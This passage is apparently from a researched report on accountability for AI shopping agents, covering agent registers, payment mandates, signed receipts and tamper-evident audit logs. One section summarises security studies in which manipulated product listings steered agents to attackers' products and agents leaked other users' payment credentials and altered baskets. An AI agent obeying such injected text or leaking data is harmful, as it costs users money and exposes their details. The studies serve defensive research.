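None of these methods guarantees that someone who suffers a loss can find a person to sue. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield argues for a public register of agents, modeled on company registration. A customer with a claim against a company does not need to track down its shareholders, because the public record gives the company's address and names someone who must accept legal papers on its behalf. AI companies predict that agents will work for days without their users, and Hadfield points out that such agents could sign contracts and hire people in that time. She argues that if these predictions come true, those who deal with agents will need a similar record.

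She does not insist on a particular liability rule. If a legislature makes the user or the developer liable, the register would link each agent to that person or company. If it makes agents legal persons, the register would record each agent's own assets and obligations. She argues that the register must be public because a private scheme can bind only its members and the parties to a transaction, not a stranger whom the agent harms.

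Hadfield's most ambitious claim is that registration could work as an "off-switch". The law would require anyone transacting with an agent to check that its registration was valid. The authorities could revoke the registration if the agent broke the rules or its developer had not trained it as the law required. Law-abiding shops, banks and suppliers would then refuse to deal with the agent, so it would lose its economic value even if its operator kept it running. In a parallel proposal for registering AI models, Hadfield notes that employers and banks already face penalties if they fail to check that a worker or a company is properly registered.

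The switch works only if counterparties really have to check the register. Hadfield takes a milder line in an article with two colleagues from the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation (Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu, 2026). The article describes a design from an August 2026 workshop in which agents register with a third party and counterparties choose how much to verify, if anything. Industry could adopt this without new legislation, so it is more likely to happen soon. The design would help people trace an agent after a loss, but it would do much less to stop the agent, which could keep trading after its removal from the register with anyone who did not check.

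Before a shop can make a compulsory check, it must realise that its customer is an agent. A shop would not think to search the register for an agent that looks like a person using Chrome. To enforce the duty against such agents, shops would have to question every customer, including people.

Legislators and scholars have proposed narrower registration schemes. A discussion draft by US Senator Mark Warner would require companies that provide agents to register with the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, before those agents could represent users on large online platforms (DLA Piper, 2026). The agency could deregister companies that did not comply (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). Because the register would list providers instead of individual agents, it would be far shorter and easier to check, but it would not show which user was behind a purchase. *Agents, Inc* (Werbach,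 2026) proposes a tiered system that relies on incentives. The basic tier gives an agent a unique identifier, the next adds legal protections as a reward for registering, and the highest requires a bond, which is money available to pay claims.

Registration would make little difference in the case of the $580 ticket, since everyone involved already knows who the others are. It would help Shambaugh much more, or someone who sent money to an agent that had asked for help. But it would help them only if the operator had registered, and operators who want to hide have the least reason to do so.

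### The costs of identification

Hadfield and colleagues acknowledge that identity systems inconvenience people, who may have to prove that they are not agents. *Google And Shopify Back Cloudflare's AI Bot Gatekeeping Initiative* (Montti, 2026) describes one response, a protocol called PACT that Cloudflare is developing with support from Google, Shopify and browser makers. It would use anonymous tokens to show that a human is involved, without repeated tests or tracking. That could spare people some inconvenience, but a shop could not use a token that reveals nothing about its holder to find out whom to sue.

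The loss of privacy is more serious. A record of everything a person's agent does could reveal their purchases, medical appointments and who they write to. Chan and colleagues warn that reduced anonymity could expose people to harassment and discourage whistleblowers. They add that leaked records could show attackers which agents are worth hijacking.

The workshop's design tries to limit this with pairwise pseudonymous identifiers, which are codes that tie an agent to a registered principal without revealing the principal's name. "Pairwise" ordinarily means that every counterparty sees a different code, so two shops cannot combine their records of one customer. The registry can trace a code to a person when necessary, and a neutral third party could hold the most sensitive data until a legal process required its release. However, two shops cheated by the same agent could not discover this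 by comparing records, and would have to ask the registry. Whoever controls the registry would have considerable power, because it would hold the information that the codes conceal.

A sensible compromise is to require more identification as the stakes rise. Hadfield and colleagues observe that people need identification to open a bank account but not to pay in cash. Likewise, an agent could buy a museum ticket anonymously but have to identify itself to borrow money or sign a lease.

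Copying also complicates identification, because most identity systems assume that the thing they identify stays the same. An operator can duplicate an agent, split it into versions that develop separately, or merge it with another. Hadfield and colleagues want identifiers to record this ancestry, and to work for agents that exist for 20 milliseconds as well as for 20 years. They do not explain what should happen to the copies when a registry revokes the original. Revocation achieves little if the copies stay registered, but if they all lose their registration, thousands of users might lose a working agent because one copy misbehaved. Identifying the principal is more reliable than identifying the software, since a person or company remains answerable however many copies are running, and a registry could stop a banned operator from registering a new agent.

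An agent can identify itself truthfully and still do something it has no permission to do. *Digital Identity for Agentic Systems* (Madhira, 2026) gives the example of a company's IT agent that orders from an outside vendor without involving the purchasing department. The vendor could fully verify the identities of the agent and the company without learning that the order was unauthorized. Madhira argues that an agent should carry its permissions in a form the other party can check. These might allow orders of up to $2,000 each and no more than $50,000 in a week.

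The same problem arises with the $580 ticket. The traveller's agent could have announced that it was an AI, signed its request and correctly named her as its principal. The airline would still have sold her a non-refundable fare, because it would not have known that she had told the agent to buy a refundable one.

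## What proves that a person authorised an agent's purchase?

If the traveller's agent had carried her instruction in a form that the airline's software could check, the airline could have refused to sell it a non-refundable fare. Payment companies are now developing such a form, called a mandate, which is a digitally signed statement of what an agent may buy or pay, within stated limits. Google and Mastercard have each published a design, and the two are compatible.

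### Signatures and hashes

Mandates use the same kind of digital signature as the signed requests that identify agents to websites. The signer uses a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The check fails if even one digit of the price has changed since signing, so a successful check means that someone who held the private key signed the mandate's exact text.

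A hash is a short code that software calculates from a file of any length. The same file always produces the same code, and a slightly different file produces an entirely different one. Nobody has a practical way to construct a second file that matches. A bank can therefore store the hash of a shopping basket without seeing the contents, and later check whether a basket presented to it is the same one. The contents stay secret only if they are hard to guess. Someone who suspected the basket held one of fifty flights could hash all fifty and compare the results with the stored one, so designers add random characters, called a salt, before calculating the hash.

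Neither technique tests whether the signer understood the document or whether it says what she wanted.

### The five roles in AP2

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. In April 2026 it gave the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops open standards. The FIDO Alliance reports that the latest version, v0.2, came out at the same time and added support for purchases made while the user is away.

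AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* divides the work among five roles. For the flight, they would be:

- the shopping agent, which finds the flight, fills the basket and carries out the purchase
- the merchant, here the airline, which sets the price and signs the basket
- the credential provider, such as a digital wallet, which holds the traveller's card details and decides whether to release them
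- the merchant payment processor, which handles the airline's card payments
- the trusted surface, the screen on which the traveller reads and approves a mandate

A language model may run any of the first four, but not the trusted surface. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which text that a model reads changes what the model does, so it treats every agent as a potential attacker. Conventional code, which behaves the same way every time, must therefore show the traveller the mandate and collect her consent. It must also carry out all the later checks, even for a merchant that uses an AI agent to talk to customers.

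One company may play several or all of the five roles. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* suggests that a bank's app, a wallet, a phone or a browser could provide the trusted surface, as could a conventional part of the shopping agent's own app. This affects who signs the mandate. AP2's *Agent Authorization* describes two arrangements. In one, the traveller signs with a digital credential that an outside issuer gave her in advance. In the other, the agent's provider shows her the mandate, asks for her consent and signs with its own key.

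The second arrangement is simpler because the traveller needs no credential, but it provides weaker evidence if she and the provider later disagree. The mandate would prove only that the provider had vouched for her consent, so a bank deciding whether she gave it would have to rely on the company she was complaining about.

### Two mandates for one basket

Before any payment, the merchant signs the basket, a record of what it is selling and at what price. The Checkout Mandate goes to the merchant and authorises the purchase of the items. The Payment Mandate goes to the credential provider, the payment processor and sometimes the card network, and authorises payment of a specific amount to a specific merchant. Both mandates contain the same hash of the signed basket. A thief who stole the Payment Mandate for the $580 ticket could not use it to buy a television, because the television basket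 would have a different hash.

Each mandate can be closed or open. A closed mandate applies to one finished basket. An open mandate is created before the basket, so it contains constraints that the basket and payment must satisfy. It also includes the agent's public key, so that no other agent can use it.

If the traveller is present at the end, she approves the closed mandates herself:

1. She tells the agent what she wants, and the agent fills a basket with the airline.
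2. The airline signs the basket.
3. The agent picks one of the cards in her wallet and drafts both mandates.
4. The trusted surface shows her the drafts. She confirms, perhaps with a fingerprint, and the surface returns signed mandates to the agent.
5. The agent sends the Payment Mandate to the wallet, which checks it and issues a payment token, a code that stands in for her card in this purchase.
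6. The agent sends the token and the Checkout Mandate to the airline, which checks that the basket is the one it signed and starts the payment.
7. The payment processor checks that the payment belongs to this basket. The processor and the airline then issue signed receipts.

In this flow, the traveller can notice the wrong fare only if the screen shows it. The sample confirmation screen in AP2's documentation, for a $150 adult Holland Lop rabbit, lists the item's name, quantity, price and total, but no return terms. On a similar screen, the traveller would see a flight for $580, which is within her limit, and might well approve it.

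If she wants the agent to book while she is at work, she signs open mandates before she leaves. AP2 requires the agent to repeat back what it thinks she wants before she signs. The agent then shops alone, drafts closed mandates for the basket it has chosen, and signs them with its own key. It presents the open and closed mandates together. The airline, the wallet and the processor check the signatures and check that the purchase satisfies the constraints she approved. Nobody has to ask her again, though a merchant that is unsure what she wants can still insist that she return and confirm.

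An open mandate is riskier than a closed one because many different baskets could satisfy it. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry time that lets the agent finish the job. It also forbids the agent from attempting a second purchase under the same mandate until the agent has a signed rejection of the first. Wallets and card networks may also refuse overlapping purchases, but AP2 does not require them to.

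### Why the $580 ticket passes

The constraints available in v0.2 are mostly about money. AP2's *Checkout Mandate* defines only two, which limit the merchants and the items. AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines eight:

- the range of acceptable amounts
- a total budget for repeated payments
- how often the agent may pay
- who may receive the money
- which card or account the agent may use
- which company may initiate a bank payment
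- when the payment may take place
- which open Checkout Mandate the payment belongs to

Suppose the traveller left her agent to book one of several flights with a few airlines she likes. Her instructions would fare as follows.

| Her instruction | Constraint in AP2 v0.2 | Who checks it | The $580 ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spend no more than $600 | Amount range | Wallet and payment processor | Passes |
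| Use one of these airlines | Allowed merchants | Airline | Passes |
| Book one seat on one of these flights | Line items | Airline | Passes |
| Buy a refundable fare | None | Nobody | Passes by default |

The agent has bought the wrong ticket, even though every signature is valid and both hashes match. AP2's sample basket, for a pair of trainers, includes the merchant's return policy as a line of text. The airline's basket could likewise include the word "non-refundable", which the airline would sign with everything else, but no constraint compares that line with what the traveller wanted.

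A partial workaround is to permit only refundable fares in the mandate. The constraint on items uses product codes, so this would require the airline to give refundable and non-refundable fares different codes. The agent would have to look up the code for every acceptable fare before the traveller left, and it could not buy a suitable fare that appeared later. AP2 does not cover how an agent works out what its user wants, and a model that overlooks the word "refundable" when shopping could also overlook it when drafting the mandate.

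The mandate might even weaken the traveller's legal position, because the airline could produce a signed document that allowed purchases of up to $600 and did not mention refunds. Without the mandate, the airline would have to argue that she appeared to authorise the purchase by giving her agent a card. Her best evidence that she had not authorised it would be her conversation with the agent, which the provider may hold.

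Mandates are much better at catching extravagant mistakes, such as the thousand pizzas or the $24 million book.

### What it would take to add "refundable"

AP2 lets others define new constraints. A definition needs a unique name, a list of its fields (marking which ones the agent can keep hidden) and an exact procedure for deciding whether a purchase complies. For a refundable fare, the fields might be the latest time the traveller can cancel, the largest fee she will accept, and whether she would take a voucher instead of money. The procedure would compare each field with the airline's terms and reject the purchase if any term was missing or worse than she allows.

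Writing this down would be easier than checking it. AP2 does not dictate what a basket contains, so airlines would have to state their refund terms in standard fields that software can compare, rather than in prose, and agree on what those fields mean. A fare that returns $400 of the $580 could be called refundable, but that is probably not what the traveller meant. The airline would then be checking its own ticket against her constraint, though if it answered falsely, the signed basket would be evidence against it.

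The constraint could protect her even before every airline had adopted it, because AP2 requires software to treat any constraint it does not recognise as failed. An airline whose system did not recognise the "refundable" constraint would have to turn the agent away or bring the traveller back to approve the final basket. This would be less convenient for her, but she would keep her $580. The airline would also learn from the constraint what she expected, and Article 8 of UNCITRAL's Model Law depends on that knowledge.

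None of this helps if the purchase involves no mandate. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) is a companion standard for agents' dealings with shops. Under its *AP2 Mandates*, mandates are active only if both the merchant and the platform running the agent support them.

### Verifiable Intent

Mastercard introduced Verifiable Intent, which it developed with Google, on 5 March 2026. Its chief digital officer, Fourez (2026), in *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*, describes it as a tamper-resistant record of what a user authorised. The specification, Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026), is an early draft. It builds the record as a chain of signed credentials, each of which names the key that must sign the next:

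1. The credential provider signs a credential for the user. It contains the last four digits of her card number and the public key of her device, and lasts about a year.
2. Her device signs her instructions. If she is approving a finished basket, the chain ends here and this credential lasts about 15 minutes. If she is delegating, it contains her constraints and the agent's public key, and lasts between 24 hours and 30 days.
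3. An agent acting alone signs the final purchase in two parts, one for the payment network and one for the merchant. A shared hash links them, and they last about five minutes.

Anyone who doubts the purchase can trace the chain from the agent to the user and from the user to the credential provider. The user's device signs the second link, so the evidence of her consent does not depend on trusting the agent's provider. This is an advantage over mandates that the agent's provider signs for her.

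The constraints in Verifiable Intent resemble AP2's. They cover merchants, items, payees, amounts, budgets and repeated payments, according to Borthwick and Msebenzi (2026). In *Verifiable Intent — environment*, a draft from outside Mastercard, Borthwick and Msebenzi propose another family of constraints, arguing that the existing ones describe the transaction but not the state of the world when the agent acts. The draft shows that outsiders can propose additions, but merchants and payment companies still have to build software that checks the new constraints.

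Mastercard distinguishes constraints that software enforces, such as the amount and the merchant, from descriptive fields that only provide context, such as brand, colour and size. Fourez gives the example of asking an agent to buy an item in the right size. Under the draft, the size field alone would not stop a purchase in the wrong size, although a list of permitted product codes could. Similarly, if someone recorded "refundable" as a description of the fare, the software would not enforce it.

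### Selective disclosure

A shop that saw the complete record of a person's instructions would learn a good deal about her. Verifiable Intent and AP2 limit this through selective disclosure, which lets the agent reveal parts of a signed document without invalidating the signature. Software adds a salt to each sensitive field and hashes it, and the signer signs the hashes instead of the fields. The agent later gives each party only the fields that party needs, with their salts. The recipient hashes each field with its salt and checks that the hash appears in the signed document, but cannot read the other fields.

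So the airline could confirm that the traveller had approved it without learning which rivals she had also approved. AP2 also allows decoy hashes, which would prevent the airline from counting those rivals. The card network could check the amount and the payee without learning where she was flying.

Using two separate mandates also helps hide her $600 limit from the airline. The limit is in the Payment Mandate, and the airline needs only the Checkout Mandate to confirm the sale. But AP2 allows a merchant to be its own payment processor, and the processor checks the Payment Mandate. An airline in both roles could see that she would have paid another $20.

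### Attacks that leave the signatures intact

Nobody tricked the flight agent into its mistake, but three security studies in 2026 examined what happens when someone deliberately misleads an agent before the signing stage.

*Whispers of Wealth* (Debi, Zhu and Gupta, 2026), the earliest study, tested a shopping agent that followed the first version of AP2 and used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model. The task was always to find outdoor basketball shoes. In ten ordinary trials, the agent never ranked an irrelevant product first. In ten trials with a manipulated product listing, it ranked the attacker's product first every time, and in six of them the ranking clearly contradicted the user's requirements. In ten more trials, the researchers tried to obtain another customer's data and succeeded twice. They concluded that cryptography protects how a purchase is carried out but not the decision behind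 it. The study was small, with one task and one model, and it measured rankings instead of completed purchases.

Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, published a much broader analysis of v0.2 in August. They divided a transaction into five phases, considered five ways of deploying the protocol, and catalogued 48 threats. To score each threat, they averaged a standard measure of software vulnerability with a measure of features specific to AI agents, such as autonomy and tool use. They then multiplied the average by 0.97, because these attacks were demonstrations and not yet known from real use. Corrupting the information an agent reads before a mandate is ready to sign, for example, scored 8.3 and 6.5 on the two measures:

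(8.3 + 6.5) ÷ 2 × 0.97 ≈ 7.2

Eight threats scored high (7.0 or more) in at least one deployment. The researchers found no complete public deployment of AP2, so they built their own test system and covered all eight threats in five demonstrations. The scores assume no added defences. They are a reasonable guide to what developers should fix first, but they don't estimate how often shoppers will lose money.

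One of the five deployments affects who answers for a purchase, because a user who buys through a marketplace may sign a mandate that names only the marketplace, while a seller she never sees supplies the goods and holds the facts needed to settle a dispute. A traveller who books through a travel site could be in the same position.

In September, *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) followed the attacks through to the signed basket. It tested the inexpensive Gemini Flash-Lite models that AP2's sample agents use by default. The agent fetched another user's payment credentials in 90% of attempts. In 56%, it produced a valid basket that differed from what the user had been shown. In 73.3%, it chose a more expensive product over a cheaper one, and the basket still matched the merchant's listing.

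This last attack worked on all seventeen Google models tested. Against one of the two models from other companies, it succeeded only 1.2% of the time, which suggests that training can make a model resistant. However, shoppers cannot verify that the model they are using has had such training.

Louck and colleagues also built a defence, A-VIP. It ties each request for payment details to the session that made it, and compares each item in the basket with the listing the user saw. These checks stopped the first two attacks without blocking any legitimate purchases. They cannot detect the third because the basket matches the listing. For that attack, A-VIP asks the user to confirm any spending her instruction did not authorise. A-VIP would probably not have helped the traveller, because her ticket could have matched its listing exactly, and it cost less than the $600 she had authorised.

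All three studies conclude that a purchase can carry valid signatures without being what the user wanted. AP2's designers also assume that agents can be misled, and they rely on constraints to limit the damage. The traveller's limit, for example, prevents her from losing more than $600 on one ticket. But constraints work only if someone sets them. Louck and colleagues found that AP2's sample agent for purchases with the user present sets none, so the last safeguard is the user's attention to the screen.

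### Mandates as evidence

Mandates could still settle some disputes. If the agent had spent $700, the traveller could point to her limit. If she denied using an agent, a mandate signed with her own device would be strong evidence against her. To verify the evidence, an investigator recalculates the hash of the signed basket, then checks that both mandates contain that hash and that the receipts refer to those mandates. Under AP2, records that pass these checks count as evidence of what the user and each company saw.

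The specification does not cover how a dispute should proceed, how long anyone must keep the records, or how a person can obtain them. Verifiable Intent also excludes dispute resolution, although Fourez promises a clear audit trail that will help resolve disputes quickly and fairly.

Getting access to the evidence may be the hardest part for the traveller. AP2 lists the shopping agent and the merchant, but not the user, as possible sources of the Checkout Mandate, so she might have to ask for it from the provider whose agent bought the wrong ticket or the airline that kept her money. If neither had saved the basket, no one could recover its contents from the hash in her wallet's records.

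## What should a receipt record, and who should sign it?

If the traveller had her own copy of the evidence, she would not have to ask the airline or her agent's provider for it. A receipt would give her a record of what happened, in addition to the mandate showing what she permitted before the purchase. It should let her prove in a dispute what her agent did, when, under whose authority and on what terms. It should also include where to complain.

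Merchants that use AP2 must already return a Checkout Receipt when they accept or reject a Checkout Mandate, and the payment processor does the same for the payment. A successful Checkout Receipt contains the issuer, the time, the result, an order number and the hash of the mandate. The traveller could use it to prove that the airline accepted an order at a certain time. She would also need the mandate to prove the terms or her authority. The receipt has no field for where to complain.

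### A receipt for the $580 ticket

A more useful receipt would have one part for her to read and another for software to check. The airline might send her this text:

> On 3 December 2026 at 14:07 UTC, we sold your shopping agent one seat from Boston to Denver on 20 January 2027 for $580. You cannot get your money back if you cancel. Your agent did not ask us for a refundable fare. You can dispute this sale by writing to the address below no later than 2 January 2027. You do not need to log in or go through your agent. If we reject your complaint, you can take it to the outside complaints body named below.

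The data behind the text might contain these fields:

| Field | Entry for the ticket | What she could prove with it |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | The airline's legal name and a receipt number | Who made the record |
| Action and result | One seat sold, Boston to Denver; successful | What happened |
| Time | 3 December 2026, 14:07 UTC | When it happened |
| Agent | The agent's identifier and its provider's name | Which software placed the order |
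| Authority | The traveller's name and the hash of her mandate | On whose behalf the agent acted |
| Conditions received | None about refunds | What the agent asked for |
| Terms | $580, non-refundable, and the hash of the full fare rules | What the airline sold |
| Complaints | Address, deadline and outside complaints body | Where she can take a dispute |
| Signatures | The airline and the agent's provider | Who vouches for the record |

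In her case the most useful field is probably "conditions received", because it would help show where her instruction got lost. If her agent had passed the job to a travel site's agent, she could compare the two companies' receipts and find the handover at which "refundable" disappeared. The authority field contains only a hash, so the airline can link the sale to her mandate without learning that she would have paid $600.

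The signatures should cover the readable text as well as the data. If the two differ, the text the customer read should bind the airline. Otherwise a company could send a reassuring summary and rely on harsher terms in the data.

Even on a receipt this full, a valid signature shows only who issued the record and that nobody has altered it since, as Toraman (2026) explains in *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts*. It does not show that the agent was right or that its information was true. Toraman also separates three facts that people tend to confuse: whether a named person approved this exact action beforehand, what another system reported afterwards, and whether the intended effect occurred. For example, a signed record of what Delta's AI Concierge told its passenger would not have shown whether her flight home was still booked.

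### What each signer could falsify

Most commercial tools for monitoring agents collect records from the agent's own software or from the systems of the company that runs it. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) argues that such records fail when people most need them. If an attacker hijacks the agent, the misbehaving code also writes the record. The company running the agent can also edit the record before anyone else sees it. *Signed, Hash-Chained Action Receipts for AI Agents* (Sahu, 2026) proposes linking each receipt to the previous one by a hash, which exposes later changes. But the signer can still leave an action unrecorded, and Toraman notes that such a chain does not reveal deletions from its end.

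*Acta Signed Receipts* (Farley, 2026) proposes a receipt format that typically relies on a proxy, a separate program that sits between the agent and the services it uses. The proxy holds the signing key, so a hijacked agent cannot forge a receipt by itself. This is a good defence against attackers, but a dishonest company running the proxy could still forge receipts.

In AP2, the party that checks a mandate signs the receipt for it, so the airline would sign the Checkout Receipt. The traveller's provider could not forge that signature. But the airline is also her opponent in the dispute, and it could misstate what her agent had asked for. The signature would help her most if the airline later gave a different account, because it could not easily deny terms it had signed.

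Both sides can also sign the same record. Under UCP, the merchant signs the basket, and the platform running the agent then signs a mandate that includes the merchant's signature. Neither can alter the joint record alone. The signatures cover the agreed basket but not what happens afterwards, so both sides would also need to sign a receipt for the completed sale.

| Signer | What it could falsify alone | What might expose it |
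|---|---|---|
| The agent or the company running it | Any action, including by leaving it out | Records that others hold |
| A proxy run by that company | The same, if the company is dishonest | Records that others hold |
| The service that received the request | What it was asked, and what it did | The agent's own signed request |
| Both sides | Nothing, unless they cooperate | Bank records or the traveller's own |

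Joint signing is best for the ticket, with each company signing the part it might later want to deny. The provider would sign the request it sent, and the airline would sign the terms and the result. Either company could hold up the process by refusing to sign, so a receipt with one signature should still count as evidence against the company that signed it.

### Sello

Figuera's own design, called Sello, has the receiving service sign. It resembles the way Apple's AirTags work: passing iPhones report a tag's location in a form that only the tag's owner can decrypt. If the airline used Sello, the process would be:

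1. The traveller, as the agent's owner, creates a pair of encryption keys and keeps the private one. An issuer puts the public one in the agent's authorization token, the credential that the agent shows to services, and signs the token.
2. The agent contacts the airline and presents the token. The airline checks the issuer's signature.
3. The airline carries out the request or refuses it.
4. The airline writes a receipt containing the agent's identifier, the type of action, the result, the time, and hashes of what the agent sent and received.
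5. It encrypts the receipt with the traveller's public key and signs the encrypted package with its own key.
6. It publishes the package in a public log, a list designed so that outsiders can detect changes to past entries.
7. The traveller searches the log using the hash of her token, checks the airline's signature, and decrypts the receipt with her private key.

The signed token stops a hijacked agent from diverting the receipts by giving the airline someone else's key. But if the traveller's provider issued the tokens, it could insert its own key, and she could not read the receipts for her purchases.

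Sello also guards against backdating. Anyone who steals the airline's signing key can put a false date inside a receipt, so Sello uses the log's recording time to check whether the receipt predates the key's cancellation.

Receipts require little computation. Figuera tested the software on an Apple M2 laptop, in runs of up to 1,000 receipts. Creating a receipt took a median of 0.45 milliseconds and checking one took 0.28. Each signed package occupied 467 bytes, and an owner could check 100,000 receipts in about 32 seconds. Figuera simulated the log on the same laptop, so these times exclude the delay of reaching a real one. A service could avoid that delay by answering the agent first and publishing the receipt afterwards.

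The receipt the traveller decrypted contains only hashes of the request and the response. To show that the fare was non-refundable, she would need the originals, which her provider may hold. The format has a field in which the airline could state the terms, but the airline doesn't have to use it.

Figuera admits three larger limits:

- An agent can avoid leaving receipts by not using participating services, and its owner cannot distinguish this from an agent that did nothing. Figuera suggests that chosen services could send regular signals during a session, so that a gap would be suspicious, but has not built this.
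- A service can collude with the company running the agent and sign a false receipt. Other services' receipts may expose the lie, since a real purchase would normally involve a wallet or a bank as well.
- Services have no reason to take part. Figuera puts adoption in 2026 at zero.

The lack of an incentive is the most serious of these, because the other two matter only once services issue receipts. Figuera suggests that regulators could require receipts, customers might pay more to services that provide them, or payment systems could settle sales only when a receipt is issued. Payment systems look the most promising, because AP2 already makes receipts part of the purchase, so merchants have to issue them to sell through it.

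### Tying statements to evidence

Someone who relied on an agent's advice needs to prove what it told them, and may need to know where the advice came from. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) designed receipts for this in *Actions with Receipts*. Each receipt identifies the exact words in the agent's answer, the passage cited for them, the version of the source, and the sequence of steps that led to the answer. One hash covers all of these, so it no longer matches if someone moves a statement into a different answer or attaches a citation from another session.

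The researchers made 1,280 substitutions of this kind, and the system detected 1,275 (99.6%). It wrongly rejected about 0.3% of genuine receipts. When the researchers stored the same information separately, in a citation and an independent log, they detected only 18% of the statements moved between records. Giving both records the same session number raised this to 23%, compared with 99% for the joint receipt.

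An intact receipt can still contain a false statement. In one test, the system rejected all 144 receipts that the researchers had tampered with. But it checked whether a source supported a statement by looking for shared words, and this check accepted all 16 statements written to fool it. The researchers also tried a stricter check, which looks for conflicts, on 384 pairs of statements and sources that human reviewers had judged. It accepted 7% of the unsupported statements, compared with 32% for word matching. It accepted 9% when the errors were of kinds that the researchers had not used to calibrate it.

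In the Air Canada case, a receipt of this type could have been intact even though the chatbot's answer was wrong. It would also have been strong evidence for Jake Moffatt, because it would have preserved both the answer and the linked page that contradicted it.

Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the design relies on the software to record the agent's steps accurately. A company could therefore feed false events to its own recorder and still produce a valid receipt. A customer in a dispute with that company would be safer if she had received her copy when the chatbot answered, before the company had any reason to change it.

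### Draft standards

Several people have submitted receipt formats to the IETF as Internet-Drafts, which lapse after six months unless renewed. The drafts described here date from April to August 2026 and are individual proposals that no IETF working group has adopted. Toraman's draft builds on a more general architecture, which the IETF published as RFC 9943 in June 2026. That architecture covers signed statements in public logs and has no rules specific to agents. AP2's receipts are further along, because working groups at the FIDO Alliance are taking over AP2's standardisation.

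Nelson (2026), in *Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization*, proposes a "delegation receipt" that the user signs and a public log records before the agent acts. It is closer to a mandate than a receipt. It lists permitted and forbidden actions, sets a time window, and includes a hash of the instructions declared by the company running the agent.

The hash of the company's instructions is a useful addition because the instructions would no longer match the hash the traveller had signed if her provider later told its agent to favour fares that paid commission. The provider could still declare vague instructions at the start, and few users would read them. Nelson's draft also bans ordinary language from the list of permitted actions, so "refundable" would need a standard code here too. The current version expires on 15 December 2026.

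Two other proposals deal with later stages. *OAuth Actor Receipts* (2026) adds a signed record each time one agent delegates to another, which would show who handled the traveller's request but not what happened to her instruction. *Action Remedy Receipts for Consequential Agent Effects* (Schrock, 2026) proposes separate receipts for the decision in a dispute and for any refund that follows, leaving the original record unchanged. With separate receipts, the traveller could prove that the airline had agreed to a refund even if the money never arrived.

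A few developers want a separate record of how to contest an action. The Agent Passport System, an open-source project, includes a "ContestabilityReceipt" in one version of its software and a minimal form of it in another. The project's proposed standard, *Agent Passport System (APS)* (Pidlisnyi, 2026), defines core receipts for an agent's intention, the decision to allow it and the result, but none for contesting an action.

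Pinto (2026), in *Contestability Bindings for Authorized Agent Actions*, develops the idea most fully. In Pinto's example, a platform's agent suspends Alice's account. The platform can prove that it authorised the suspension, but Alice took no part in that authorisation and may not know where to object. Pinto would attach a signed record to the authorisation itself, stating:

- which forum hears complaints, and where to send them
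- who may complain, and under what procedure
- when the deadline falls, and what event starts the clock
- whether a complaint pauses the action
- who chose the forum

The platform could not quietly substitute another forum afterwards. It also could not shorten Alice's time to complain by claiming to have notified her earlier, because the complaint period must start from an event with independent proof, such as delivery. Alice must be able to access the record without relying on the suspended account.

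Software can verify that a forum agreed to hear complaints, but not that the forum is independent, affordable or still operating, so Pinto does not promise fairness. If the platform alone chose the forum, the software reports the choice as "unilateral", so Alice would at least know that before deciding whether to complain there. Pinto has working test software, but no independent team has built the system from the draft.

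### Who gets the copy?

Under AP2, the Checkout Receipt goes to the shopping agent. The Payment Receipt goes to the shopping agent, the credential provider and, where relevant, the card network. The traveller receives neither receipt directly, so she depends on her agent's provider or her wallet to pass a copy on. Sello gives the receipt to the agent's owner, which is better for her as a buyer.

When she asks for the refund, whether she gets a receipt depends on how she asks. If she sends her own agent, the airline is the receiving service, and under Sello it would have to give her a receipt marked "denied". If she types her request into the airline's chat window herself, she has no token and gets no receipt. The airline's refund agent might generate receipts as it consults other systems, but those would go to the airline, which owns the agent. People who deal directly with a company's agent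 are therefore the least likely to receive proof of what it did.

A rule could require a business to give people a receipt when its agent decides their purchase, payment, booking or claim. When the agent belongs to a private person, the duty should fall on the agent's provider, much as the EU's disclosure duty does. The rule should cover refusals as well as sales, but not every question someone asks a chatbot, because people would soon ignore so many receipts. The receipt should arrive with the decision, in a form the recipient can keep and check without an account.

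The rule also needs a consequence for breaking it, because a company with a weak case may prefer not to issue a receipt. A court or complaints body could accept the customer's reasonable account of what the agent said unless the company produced a receipt. Neither Figuera nor Hu and colleagues tested whether receipts help people win disputes, so a regulator should try the rule in one industry first, such as air travel.

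Farley's format leaves out the full request and any sensitive details, which protects people if a record leaks but would also leave the traveller without the terms of her ticket. A sensible receipt would record in full what the agent told the counterparty, agreed with her or refused her, and include only salted hashes of the rest, such as another customer's details or the limits set by the agent's principal. The business would keep the originals in case a forum needed them.

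Public logs require more caution. Sello encrypts the receipt, but anyone can see which service signed it, and anyone with the agent's token can find all the entries linked to that token. A series of entries from a fertility clinic could reveal a good deal even if nobody could read their contents. Pinto likewise warns against naming affected people in public records. For ordinary purchases and refunds, a copy sent directly to the person concerned would usually be enough.

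Criminals could collect card details by sending fake receipts with a false complaints address. Businesses should therefore publish their real complaints address on their websites, where people can check it before they reply.

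## Can an audit trail show what an agent really did?

A receipt for the $580 ticket would prove that the airline sold it and on what terms, but not how the agent chose it. The agent may have looked for refundable fares, found none under $600 and bought the next best thing. Or it may have dropped the word "refundable" from the traveller's instruction before it searched. Finding out requires an audit trail that records the instruction, each search, the results and the final order in sequence. The provider normally keeps that record, so the traveller needs reason to believe that it was complete in the first place and that nobody has altered it since. Cryptography is very good at showing whether a record has been altered, but offers little help in showing whether it was complete.

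### How a log becomes tamper-evident

The simplest protection is a hash chain, like the one Sahu proposed for receipts. If the provider later changes entry 40, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 41. Correcting entry 41 changes that entry's hash too, so the provider must rewrite every later entry to hide the change. This is easy for a provider that holds the whole log, because a computer can recalculate thousands of hashes in a moment. The forgery fails only if someone outside the company has kept one of the later original hashes.

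Checking a long chain is also slow. To confirm that one early entry belongs to a chain of a million, the traveller would have to work through nearly all the others. A Merkle tree makes this much quicker. For a log of eight receipts, it works as follows:

1. Software hashes each receipt, which gives eight hashes.
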